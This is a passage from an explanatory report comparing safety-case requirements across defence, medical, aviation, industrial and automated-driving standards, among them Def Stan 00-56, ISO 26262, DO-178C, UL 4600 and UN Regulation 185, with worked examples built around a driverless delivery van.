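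Issue 8 is stricter about unfavourable evidence and requires the contractor's engineering work to be "capable of detecting counter-evidence", meaning signs that the product may not meet its safety requirements. A contractor that ran only the tests it expected to pass would breach this clause, however many results it collected.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns its teams that the safety case may not be among a contract's deliverables, and that they must provide for its delivery in the contract if they want another company to take over support of the equipment. The contractor normally delivers a safety case report rather than the full case, along with documents such as a hazard log report and a "command summary" for the officer who will manage the risk in service. The two sides agree the format and content of each document and record them in a safety management plan.

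For simple products, the contractor may not need to write a safety case report. In the Ministry's example, the supplier of an ordinary commercial winch might provide only a summary of its hazards (trapped hands), failure modes (locking or sticking) and load limits. If the Ministry then puts the winch in a lifeboat system, the safety case for that system has to consider how people will use it, which may lead to adding a guard around the moving parts. The supplier could not have made that decision without knowing about the lifeboat.

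The contractor has more freedom in choosing the evidence than in choosing the conclusion. It has to argue that the risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but only an accountable person in the Ministry can decide that they are.

Notes in the standard also cover machine learning. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that implements it, but this may be impossible when a program has learned its behaviour from data. In that case the Ministry accepts "alternative arguments", without describing any. It also recognises that an autonomous system may behave unexpectedly because of the way it works, and wants the contractor to find out whether each unexpected behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence. The notes leave room for new techniques but give the first supplier of a learned system little guidance.

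### Guidance that looks like a requirement

The Ministry's 2024 procedure for its own teams is much more specific than the standard. It lists nine things that a safety case should provide evidence of "as a minimum", including that the safety requirements are valid, that staff in key roles are competent and that the assessment suits the equipment and its risk.

An annex headed "Typical Content" outlines what a safety case report contains, including an executive summary, a list of assumptions, emergency arrangements, operating limits and the independent auditor's findings. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the annex as a template for projects to tailor. With the Ministry's agreement, a contractor could use quite different headings and still comply with 00-56.

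The procedure also ranks arguments in a way that resembles the 1997 software standard. It prefers deductive arguments to inductive ones, and inductive ones to those that depend on expert testimony or on custom and practice. The Ministry considers evidence about the product more credible than an appeal to the process that produced it.

For ships, aircraft and other large systems, the Ministry's teams must also use a Safety Case Maturity Tool, which compares a delivered report with a generic "ideal" safety case and identifies gaps. Teams do not have to rewrite existing cases to match the ideal. The Ministry evidently has a view of what a good safety case contains, but uses it to assess delivered reports rather than prescribing it to contractors in advance.

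### Thirteen topics or four goals

According to Inge and colleagues, the Ministry's flexibility lets each project tailor its approach but makes the requirement ambiguous, which leads to inefficiency. They often see long reports on minor equipment that poses very little hazard, while accident investigators keep finding problems that the safety cases for complex systems had missed. Consultants often write the safety case for a product that already exists, with little access to information about its design or use. The paper gives no figures on cost or length, so these are the observations of three experienced practitioners, two of whom work in the Ministry's procurement organisation, one as head of its ship safety team.

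Their main example is a list in the Ministry's maritime safety regulations. The regulator recommends that authors build the argument on suitable "risk control systems", and offers thirteen:

- safety and environmental management arrangements
- certification
- safe design and construction
- maintenance
- management of change
- documentation
- crewing, competence and training
- incident reporting
- emergency preparedness
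- the safe operating envelope
- the live safety case and its reports
- requirements management
- checks on internal assurance

The regulator gives each of the thirteen topics only a short description. The list derives from work that Inge and a colleague published in 2008 for a different purpose, which was to check how well a complex organisation managed safety from end to end. An author who uses the list as an outline for a safety case is tempted to write roughly the same amount under every heading, or to pad the irrelevant ones. The report on a galley oven could then devote as much space to crewing levels as to burns. One of the thirteen topics is the safety case itself, which can hardly be evidence for itself. Inge and colleagues conclude that the regulator has provided a list of relevant topics but not the structure of a compelling argument.

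The Ministry's aircraft teams already use the proposed structure. Its top claim is that the product is acceptably safe to operate within defined procedures and limits, and four goals support this claim. The proposal also includes two skeleton arguments for simple equipment, with examples of suitable evidence.

| Goal | Equipment with negligible safety impact | Simple equipment with known hazards |
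|---|---|---|
| The product is safe as designed | A CE mark, or the original manufacturer's endorsement of a spare part | A qualified person's declaration that the chosen standards suit the application, with certificates and test results |
| The team has identified the hazards and manages them | A qualified person's declaration that the item has no specific hazards | A qualified person's declaration that standards or safety information control every identified hazard |
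| The product is safe to operate and maintain | The same declaration, covering the lack of any need for special instructions | References to the relevant manuals, training and operating limits |
| The safety management system ensures safe practices | Documents describing the system, with defect or incident reports | The same, with audit reports |

With the first skeleton, one generic safety case can cover a list of items. Only the list and the record of the qualified person's assessment are specific to the equipment. The second skeleton is a template that authors fill in with evidence for each item, but they can write the argument for the fourth goal once and reuse it.

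Inge and colleagues acknowledge that templates encourage people to assume the conclusion. They therefore do not accept "documentation" as a hazard control unless the author names the document and checks that it contains the right details for that system. A written safety procedure also carries little weight without evidence that somebody followed it for the product being assessed.

Another weakness of the first skeleton is that a single declaration supports two of its four goals, so the reduction in paperwork is worthwhile only if the initial sorting is reliable. If the qualified person listed a rechargeable torch but overlooked the risk of its battery catching fire in a confined compartment, the CE mark would not reveal the mistake, because it does not cover use in a warship. The remaining evidence is mostly about management, so the error might go unnoticed until somebody reported an incident.

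### What "proportionate" means and who decides

The maritime regulations recommend a safety case "proportionate to the perceived level of safety risk" but set no number of pages, tests or hours. Inge and colleagues describe this as a happy medium between "recklessly scant and paralyzingly comprehensive". They would consider how complex the equipment is, how it connects to the larger system and how much harm it could do. They would also shift the emphasis from design in the early stages to operating arrangements as the equipment enters service.

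The Ministry's 2024 procedure similarly refers to complexity and risk, but it doesn't repeat the third factor from 2007, the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. That factor would matter for a small device controlled by a new kind of learned software, which might look simple and fairly harmless but still deserve close study because nobody has experience of how it fails.

The project team judges how much assurance it needs and decides when to stop the analysis, with advice from competent people inside and outside the project. The team, the contractor and any approval authority also agree on a safety integrity requirement, which indicates how rigorous the argument must be. Under the skeleton arguments for the simplest naval equipment, the qualified person who signs the declaration has much of this responsibility. If a project can't resolve a serious shortfall, the team or the independent auditor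 can ask the defence safety regulator to advise and help arbitrate.

The team has to know the risk to decide how much analysis is proportionate, but it needs analysis to know the risk. The Ministry's answer is to begin with a short, structured review of the likely hazards and then set the extent of the safety case. This helps the engineers more than it helps a bidder, who has to price the work before anyone has done much of it. A bidder who assumes a limited safety case can offer a lower price, and the two sides may discover only later that they expected different amounts of work.

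### Fixing more for complex systems

The Ministry has begun to specify more for equipment on which a whole ship depends. In 2023 it issued Def Stan 02-904, which covers "safety critical items" on surface ships. These include items whose failure could kill several people, cut off a diver's life support or cause the loss of the ship, and items that protect against such events. The standard requires the people responsible to identify each item's safety functions and set performance standards for them. They must then set up a scheme to verify that the item meets those standards and continues to do so.

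A firefighting pump, for example, might have to deliver a certain flow within a certain time. Its supplier can then argue that the pump meets this figure without having to estimate the risk of a fire on a ship it knows little about. The Ministry already used this approach for submarines, and the offshore oil industry uses it too. It makes the supplier's task more definite, but the performance standards can still differ between ships because they are based on each ship's hazards.

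In 2024, Inge and colleagues expected IEC 63187, a standard the International Electrotechnical Commission was still drafting, to make those figures easier to derive. Under the draft, the designers of a large defence system pass safety objectives down to the suppliers of its parts, and suppliers pass back up any hazard they cannot control alone. The draft also allows for parts of different ages, such as an old radar on a new ship.

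### Infusion pumps and hospital software

Regulators of medical technology have left the evidence open while fixing other elements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. Its 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, recommends that manufacturers include a safety assurance case when they apply to market a new pump.

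Because the FDA's guidance covers one type of device, it can be specific about what might go wrong. It lists categories of hazard, including electrical, software, biological and user-related ones, with examples of each. A naval standard that has to cover both winches and warships could not be this specific. The manufacturer still chooses the structure of the argument and most of the tests. The guidance is also not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another way of satisfying the law. Most new pumps also have to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the FDA's reviewers have a point of comparison that assessors of one-off military systems usually lack.

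In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that puts the software into use. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician, and must produce a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The standards leave the choice of evidence to each organisation, which also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its plan.

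Both standards apply to AI products. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. It expects suppliers to comply with DCB0129 and users to comply with DCB0160. A scribe might, for example, drop the word "not" from "not allergic to penicillin". The manufacturer would have to assess that hazard for the product in general, and the hospital for its own clinics, where doctors may not have time to read the draft. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test consultations, so two suppliers could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

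### Whether the flexibility is worth its cost

One of the main arguments for leaving the evidence open is that it keeps responsibility with the company. Bloomfield and Bishop point out that if a company follows prescriptive rules and still has an accident, the rules and the people who wrote them appear to be at fault. A company that has chosen its own evidence can't shift the blame so easily. They also point out that prescriptive rules can become outdated and stop companies from adopting current best practice.

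Another reason is the variety of military work. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline can make separate safety arguments in commercial aviation because airlines operate in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft lack such a context and many of their tasks are inherently dangerous, so the Authority wants a single safety case that takes account of how the operator will use the aircraft.

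But the Authority also reports problems from leaving the contents too vague. Its audits found that people poorly understood how to develop a robust safety case, especially when buying a new aircraft. Too often, they produced a collection of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim. Because of these gaps, managing safety later often meant restricting what the aircraft could do in service.

A study commissioned by the Authority recommended in 2016 that its regulations clearly define how a safety case is developed. The Authority's manual now sets out a model with five parts: the operating context, the management of hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the safety case and an effective safety management system. This is close to the remedy that Inge and colleagues propose for ships. Both give safety case authors a common structure and let them choose the evidence. This seems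 sensible, since the complaints about ships and aircraft are mainly about missing or unstructured arguments. A common structure is less helpful to bidders pricing the work, who still have to guess how much evidence the Ministry will want under each heading.

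## Standards that list the evidence or the topics to be covered

DO-178C, the aviation guidelines for airliner software, lists what developers have to achieve at each level of risk, so they have less to guess. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the main standards for industrial and automotive electronics, work in a similar way. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, instead lists topics. The developer has to address every relevant topic in its safety case but largely chooses its own evidence.

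### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety functions that depend on electronics or software, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor. Other committees have adapted it for machinery, process plants and cars. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 has the strictest requirements.

The developer works out the required SIL from the risk. Suppose that a storage tank without protection would burst about once in 10 years, and that its operator could accept one burst in 20,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve would have to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it could fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it was needed. SIL 3 covers functions that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands, so the valve and its controls need SIL 3.

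A new program's failures come from mistakes in its design, so engineers can't estimate how often it will fail from the records of similar programs, as they can with a valve that sticks. The standard therefore grades development methods. It makes no recommendation about formal methods (specifications in mathematical notation) for software requirements at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to record the reason and agree it with the assessor, who must come from a separate organisation at SIL 4.

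A SIL 3 function should fail about a tenth as often as a SIL 2 function, but nobody has shown that the extra software methods for SIL 3 achieve this. Bloomfield and Bishop criticized the old British software standard because its rules for the middle levels had little basis in science, and the same criticism applies here.

IEC 61508 requires documents from each stage of the system's life and a functional safety assessment, in which independent people judge whether the system has achieved the safety it needs. No clause obliges the developer to write an argument that connects those documents to a claim that the system is safe. Published accounts differ on whether the standard requires a safety case, and Cieslik and colleagues include it among the standards that centre on one, but its requirements don't support that reading. The 2010 edition does require component suppliers to provide a "safety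 manual", but this contains instructions for the buyer on using the component safely. A developer may still choose to write a safety case, and the assessor would probably welcome it, since somebody has to work out what the documents show as a whole.

### From a hazard to a work product in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. Unlike IEC 61508, it requires a safety case, as *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) points out. The standard has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, and D is the strictest.

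For the driverless delivery van that has to stop for pedestrians, one hazardous event is that a software fault prevents the van from braking while somebody crosses ahead of it. The developer rates this event on three scales. Severity is in the highest class because the van could kill the person. Exposure is also in the highest class because people cross in front of the van on almost every trip. Controllability is in the worst class because the van has no driver to step in and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. If people crossed the van's path much less often, exposure would drop by one class and the result would be ASIL C.

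The developer then writes a safety goal, such as "the van brakes when a person is in its path". The goal carries ASIL D, and so do the software requirements derived from it, unless the developer divides the work between sufficiently independent parts of the design. Programmers test each small unit of code. ISO 26262 lists three measures of structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests exercise.

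| Structural coverage of a software unit | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: the tests run every instruction | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage: the tests take both outcomes of every decision | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

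Suppose one unit triggers the van's brakes if either the camera or the radar detects a person. One test, with only the camera detecting a person, runs every instruction. Adding a test in which neither sensor detects anyone covers both branches. Both tests would pass even if a programmer had accidentally disconnected the radar signal. MC/DC requires a third test, in which only the radar detects a person, and that would reveal the mistake.

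The three measures are alternatives, so the developer need not use them all. It must choose a suitable combination, should prefer the highly recommended ones, and must explain why its choice is adequate. It may also use a measure that isn't in the table. ISO 26262 sets no target percentage for any of the three, so the developer must also justify the target it chooses. If coverage is too low, the developer must add tests or give a rationale based on other methods.

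Verification produces a verification specification, which describes the planned tests, and a verification report, which records their results and coverage. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that Part 2 of ISO 26262 requires the safety case to compile such documents, so an assessor would quickly notice if the verification report for the braking unit were missing. For ASIL D, the people who carry out the final functional safety assessment must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, though they may work for the same company.

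The compiled documents show that the developer followed the table, but the developer still has to argue why MC/DC testing of this unit makes the van safe enough.

### Objectives by software level in DO-178C

DO-178C sets objectives for the developer and usually doesn't prescribe how to meet them. The software level depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, and the level determines which objectives apply. For some objectives, someone other than the person who produced the work must check it.

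| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, with a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

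Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. Level A adds MC/DC testing and a check on any compiled code that engineers can't trace back to the source code. But the number of independent checks falls from 30 at Level A to 18 at Level B. The biggest drop in objectives is between Levels C and D. At Level D, the developer no longer has to review the source code.

DO-178C leaves its overall argument implicit, but Rushby reconstructs the reasoning behind one small part, on reviews of the high-level software requirements. He suggests that these reviews support the claim that the software requirements correctly represent the requirements for the whole system. Showing that the software requirements include everything the system needs and nothing extra would establish this. But only two of the seven objectives in this part of DO-178C correspond to those two points.

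Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed the argument for DO-178C as a whole. He interprets some of the standard's objectives as reasons for confidence. One such objective is that every requirement should be verifiable. A requirement that the software respond "promptly" might be correct, but a reviewer would struggle to check it, so vague wording reduces confidence in the review. *Safety-Critical Adaptation* uses the term "implicit safety case" for reasoning that exists only in people's minds, but admits that the term contradicts itself, because a safety case has to be in writing.

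DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer gives a rationale that they satisfy the objectives. This is difficult because, as Rushby points out, DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its own methods. For example, to replace some tests with static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, a company would have to show that the analysis is as good as the tests, which requires knowing what the tests contributed.

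### Prompt elements in UL 4600

Work on UL 4600 began in the spring of 2018, soon after a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, worked with the safety company Edge Case Research. Philip Koopman, the company's chief technology officer, was the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the standard. They came from developers such as Uber, Aurora and Argo AI, as well as an insurance company, universities, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group.

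UL 4600 uses the British defence definition of a safety case. Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which are items that a safety case must or should address. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to spotting black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt element has one of four grades.

| Grade | When the developer may depart from it |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never, if the developer wants to claim conformance |
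| Required | Only if the element does not fit this vehicle or its use, with the reason on record |
| Highly recommended | If the developer records a good reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Freely, without giving a reason |

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list a fifth label, "pitfall", which warns of a mistake developers are prone to make.

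A developer can often address a difficult condition by excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD) instead of making the vehicle cope with it, but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. The safety case still has to cover unforecast snow that begins during a trip. The developer might argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and present evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for occasional stops to be acceptable. The same argument would fail in a city where it snows every week in winter.

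UL uses the term "item", which is slightly broader than "vehicle" because it includes any infrastructure, service or support process that safety depends on. If the van relies on a remote server to plan its route, the safety case has to cover the server as well.

### One clause, from requirement to conformance

Clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires the developer to mitigate the risks of software updates. One of its prompt elements, 14.6.2.2, requires the developer to consider whether an update affects the safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI compares a measurement with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. The van's developer claims that the van commands braking within 0.5 seconds of a pedestrian's step, so a suitable SPI would flag any recorded response longer than 0.5 seconds.

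As Ratiu and colleagues explain, an SPI can disprove a claim but not prove it. The claim is false if the van breaches the threshold, but it may still be false if the van never does, because the SPI may not catch every failure.

A software update could change when the van starts timing its response, from the moment a person first appears in the raw camera images to the moment the van recognises the object as a person. If the van needs 0.3 seconds to recognise a pedestrian and another 0.4 seconds to command braking, the old software would record 0.7 seconds and flag the encounter, but the new software would record 0.4 seconds and not flag it, although the pedestrian would be in just as much danger.

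To show conformance, the developer must point to the part of the safety case that covers updates. The prompt element is required, and the developer can't dismiss it as irrelevant because the van receives updates and uses SPIs. The evidence might be a procedure for reviewing updates and a record of the engineers checking each SPI against the new software. Elsewhere, UL 4600 requires the developer to link SPI data to the software version it came from, so that nobody mixes old and new response times.

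The development team first assesses its own case. An independent assessor then finds that the engineers followed the procedure for the braking software but overlooked the change to the clock, and records that the safety case does not satisfy this element. The developer restores the old starting point, reanalyses the trips since the update and corrects the claim about response times if necessary. Once the assessor is satisfied with the new record and the remaining elements of the clause, the finding for Clause 14.6.2 can change to conformance.

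Other grades would have given the developer more freedom. Prompt element 6.5.1.3 highly recommends that developers estimate the remaining risk using leading metrics, which give early warning. Developers should then compare these estimates with lagging metrics, which count events such as crashes and near misses. A company with two slow shuttles on a private road might leave this out because it would wait years for enough incidents to make the comparison. It would have to record that reason, and the assessor could reject it.

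Under the first edition of ANSI/UL 4600, the assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers from one of the standard's principal contributors. The second edition also requires the assessor to examine the technical substance, as Koopman (2022) explains in the blog post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2*. An assessor working under the first edition could have accepted a neat record of the SPI review without checking when timing began.

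### What UL 4600 leaves open

The third and current edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) was published on 17 March 2023 and extended the standard to autonomous trucks. The American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026. The earlier editions appeared in April 2020 and March 2022.

UL 4600 lets developers choose their own technology and design process. It does not require lidar, for example, or any particular kind of machine learning. The standard requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but prescribes no method for most of the evidence. A developer may use ISO 26262 for the electronics and a military standard for another part of the same vehicle, or justify a different choice.

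UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 contains no pass or fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. The standard also doesn't cover the road testing of prototypes where safety depends on a human driver or supervisor. In UL's example, a vehicle wrongly tries to hand control to a passenger with three seconds' warning. UL 4600 covers the attempted handover but not whether three seconds is long enough.

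The developer therefore has to define "safe". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes UL 4600, which defines an item as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". By itself, this definition is circular, because a developer could set a lenient target, meet it and call the vehicle safe. UL considers how much risk society should accept a legal, policy and ethical question outside the standard, so somebody else has to judge the target.

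In one prompt element, UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks from all the hazards instead of judging each one separately. A developer who omitted this sum would need a good reason. The sum makes a lenient target harder to hide. If a vehicle had 200 hazards and each caused one death per billion kilometres, every hazard might look acceptable, but together they would cause one death every 5 million kilometres, many times the rate for human drivers in the United States.

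### Machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

Parts of ISO 26262, such as its recommendation to measure branch coverage, make little sense for a neural network. A program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions and contains few decisions, so a handful of images may be enough to achieve full branch coverage. The network's ability to recognise objects depends on millions of numbers it learned from data, and branch coverage is no evidence that those numbers are any good.

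ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires the developer to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, and to write an assurance argument that the component meets them. It also defines a separate life cycle for data, with requirements, design, checks and maintenance, much like the one for software. The developer must also analyse the causes of errors, test the trained component and monitor it in use.

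For the van, the developer might require night images of people in dark clothing, taken with the van's own cameras at every distance that matters for braking. It would keep the test images separate from the training images, check for missing groups such as wheelchair users, and explain what the van does when the network fails to detect someone. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum number of images or maximum error rate. A developer therefore knows which subjects to cover but still has to defend its own figures, much as it would under UL 4600.

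ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system (ADS). While the committee was still drafting it, Cieslik and colleagues expected it to provide a pattern for an ADS safety case and to define both positive risk balance and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. An argument about a learned component would be one part of such a case. For example, the van's night-vision network could miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and still be acceptable if the radar reliably detected the pedestrians it missed. The developer can make that argument only at the level of the whole system, and would have to show that the radar and the camera do not miss the same people.

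ISO issued one document as a publicly available specification and the other as a technical specification, not as full international standards. It uses these two forms when a subject is still developing or when committees need a document quickly.

### What lists reveal and what they encourage

A list makes it easier to see what is missing. A developer who had never thought about snow in April might not notice that an argument omits it, and the assessor might not either. If a list includes it, both have to address it or justify leaving it out. This matters particularly for driverless vehicles, because new companies can learn from the list about hazards that others discovered through bad experiences. Lists of evidence also help with bidding and planning, since a supplier of Level B software knows its 69 objectives before it writes any code.

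The danger is that a team with a deadline will work to complete the list, writing a sentence under each of several hundred prompt elements without learning anything about its vehicle. In the *Mobility Engineering* article, Koopman replies that developers misunderstand the length of UL 4600, and that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". That is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork, but the developer first decides what matters, and an assessor short of time may not question hundreds of plausible reasons for leaving things out. The 2022 change to the assessor's role was probably a more important defence against box-ticking than anything in the lists.

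Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." A company has to construct its own argument first and then check it against the list. Conformance also brings no special certificate, so a company has less reason to pursue it for advertising. However, outsiders may never know whether a company conforms. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessment report describes how far the developer has met the requirements but not what is in the safety case, and the developer doesn't have to publish technical details.

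Lists also become outdated as systems change. Rushby observes that guidelines such as DO-178C are based on experience with earlier systems and may not cover the hazards of new ones. The good record of airliner software is therefore less reassuring when a system combines aircraft and ground equipment in new ways. The MC/DC test that found the disconnected radar signal would not reveal that a neural network misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow.

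UL's defenders answer that a list of topics ages more slowly than a list of methods because it doesn't tie anyone to a technology. This is largely true. For example, "Consider whether the training data are biased" will still be good advice when today's networks are obsolete. UL also says that its lists are not exhaustive and that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". In 2020, UL expected to keep the standard current by updating it about once a year, but it published only two new editions in the following six years.

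UL 4600 shares a weakness with DO-178C in that it leaves part of its safety argument unstated. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, found that the standard and the literature around it give many examples of safety performance indicators (SPIs) but often don't state how these contribute to safety. They wrote out the missing argument and raised 11 objections to it. One is that no set of indicators can be sufficient in an open and changing environment. Another is that an early warning may not leave engineers enough time to act.

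They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash occurs and none of the lower-level SPIs gave a warning, the developer knows that its set of SPIs has a gap. This check is sensible, but in that example the developer learns of the gap only after a crash that may have hurt somebody.

Developers also need more help with the argument than UL 4600 provides, because it contains criteria for assessing a safety case but no model of one. Wagner and Carlan, of Edge Case Research, therefore published the first nine levels of a template that developers can adapt. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its ODD. Three branches support the claim: the organisation manages safety well, the system is safe by design, and the operator deals with hazards that appear on the road. Wagner and Carlan sell related services, but the need is real, and Inge and colleagues found the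 same problem with the British navy's thirteen topics.

A list of evidence works best where the technology changes slowly and a long safety record supports the methods, as with conventional airliner software. Automated driving does not yet have such a record, so a list of topics suits it better. But a topic list moves much of the judgement from the committee to the assessor, who must decide whether the developer's evidence and threshold are good enough. A company could use both, with ISO 26262 for faults in the van's braking electronics and UL 4600 to check that the complete safety case covers the snow, the remote server and the next software update.

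### Four standards compared

| Does it fix... | Def Stan 00-56 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form? | Partly. It requires a structured argument, but each project agrees the format | Partly. The safety case compiles named work products | Partly. It names the documents but requires no overall safety argument | Partly. It requires claims, argument and evidence, but no notation or layout |
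| The topics? | Only in broad terms | Yes, for faults in electronics and software | Yes, for software | Yes, in detail, and developers must add any that are missing |
| The methods? | No. The contractor justifies its choice | It recommends methods by ASIL and accepts alternatives with a rationale | Mostly no, apart from certain kinds of test coverage | Mostly no |
| The amount of testing? | No | No. It names coverage measures without a percentage | Partly. It requires full structural coverage of the kind set for Levels A to C, but no number of hours | No |
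| The threshold? | Risks must be tolerable and ALARP, which the Ministry judges case by case | Only for random hardware failures | No. Aircraft regulations set the acceptable failure rates | No. The developer defines acceptable risk |
| The independence of the assessor? | No. The Ministry's team may appoint an independent auditor | Yes. It increases with the ASIL, up to a separate department or company | Partly. It requires independent checks on up to 30 objectives, and an aviation authority approves the result | Yes, but the assessor may work for the same company |

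## What vehicle law requires of a safety case for automated driving

UL 4600 is voluntary, but a developer must comply with the law of any country where it wants to sell. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both make the safety case central to judging an automated driving system (ADS). Their technical requirements are largely the same, but their legal force is very different.

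### Two texts with different legal force

Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. They use type approval, so an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Participating countries recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The GTR comes under a 1998 agreement, which the United States, China and Canada have also joined. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

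The World Forum voted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" as the time to entry into force, which was wrong for No. 185. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of a "draft" regulation. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. In early December 2026, No. 185 is therefore still legally a draft, although experts met in October to discuss how to implement it.

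A GTR has no such waiting period. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the World Forum's vote establishes the GTR, and each country in the 1998 agreement should then begin its own process for adopting some or all of it. A country that decides it can't do so sends the World Forum a written explanation, so it can vote for the GTR and never apply it. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its vehicle standards "in the coming years".

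Both texts cover systems that hand control back to a person at the limits of their operational design domain (ODD). Neither covers adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Both would cover the driverless delivery van, since No. 185 applies to goods vehicles as well as cars and buses.

The drafters deliberately avoided a fixed driving test. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring in service. The minutes are in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules.

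### What the manufacturer has to write

The safety case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the top claim in the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. The ADS must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

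The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, described the structure of the draft GTR in comments to NHTSA. The manufacturer writes a description of the system, a safety concept and the argument, and an independent reviewer then assesses the case. The Alliance complained that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. It wants the regulation to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, as ISO 26262 does.

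Much of the detail concerns scenarios, the situations in which the developer tests the vehicle. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirements look demanding, but the quoted wording is useful. The safety concept has to explain how the manufacturer found its scenarios and show that they include three kinds of situation:

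| Situation | Meaning | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Normal driving, with no fault and no emergency | The van passes a row of parked cars |
| Critical | The ADS must act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe | A pedestrian steps into the lane 25 metres ahead |
| Failure | A fault affects the ability of the ADS to drive | The front camera stops working in traffic |

The manufacturer must draw on data, expert knowledge and random variation for its scenarios. For the van, it might take some scenarios from recordings of the district and others from engineers' knowledge of how children behave near an ice-cream van. A computer could then randomly vary details in each one, such as the pedestrian's speed or the wetness of the road. Each method makes up for a weakness in another, since recordings contain few rare events, experts overlook things, and random variation can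 only alter a scenario that somebody has already described.

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of No. 185, whose wording also appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, requires the manufacturer to describe how its selection of these scenarios covers the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the ADS will encounter. The selection must include scenarios in which the ADS has to begin a fallback response, such as stopping the van safely when unforecast snow begins to fall. The manufacturer must also use suitable techniques to explore the range of values within a scenario, so testing one pedestrian at one walking speed would not be enough.

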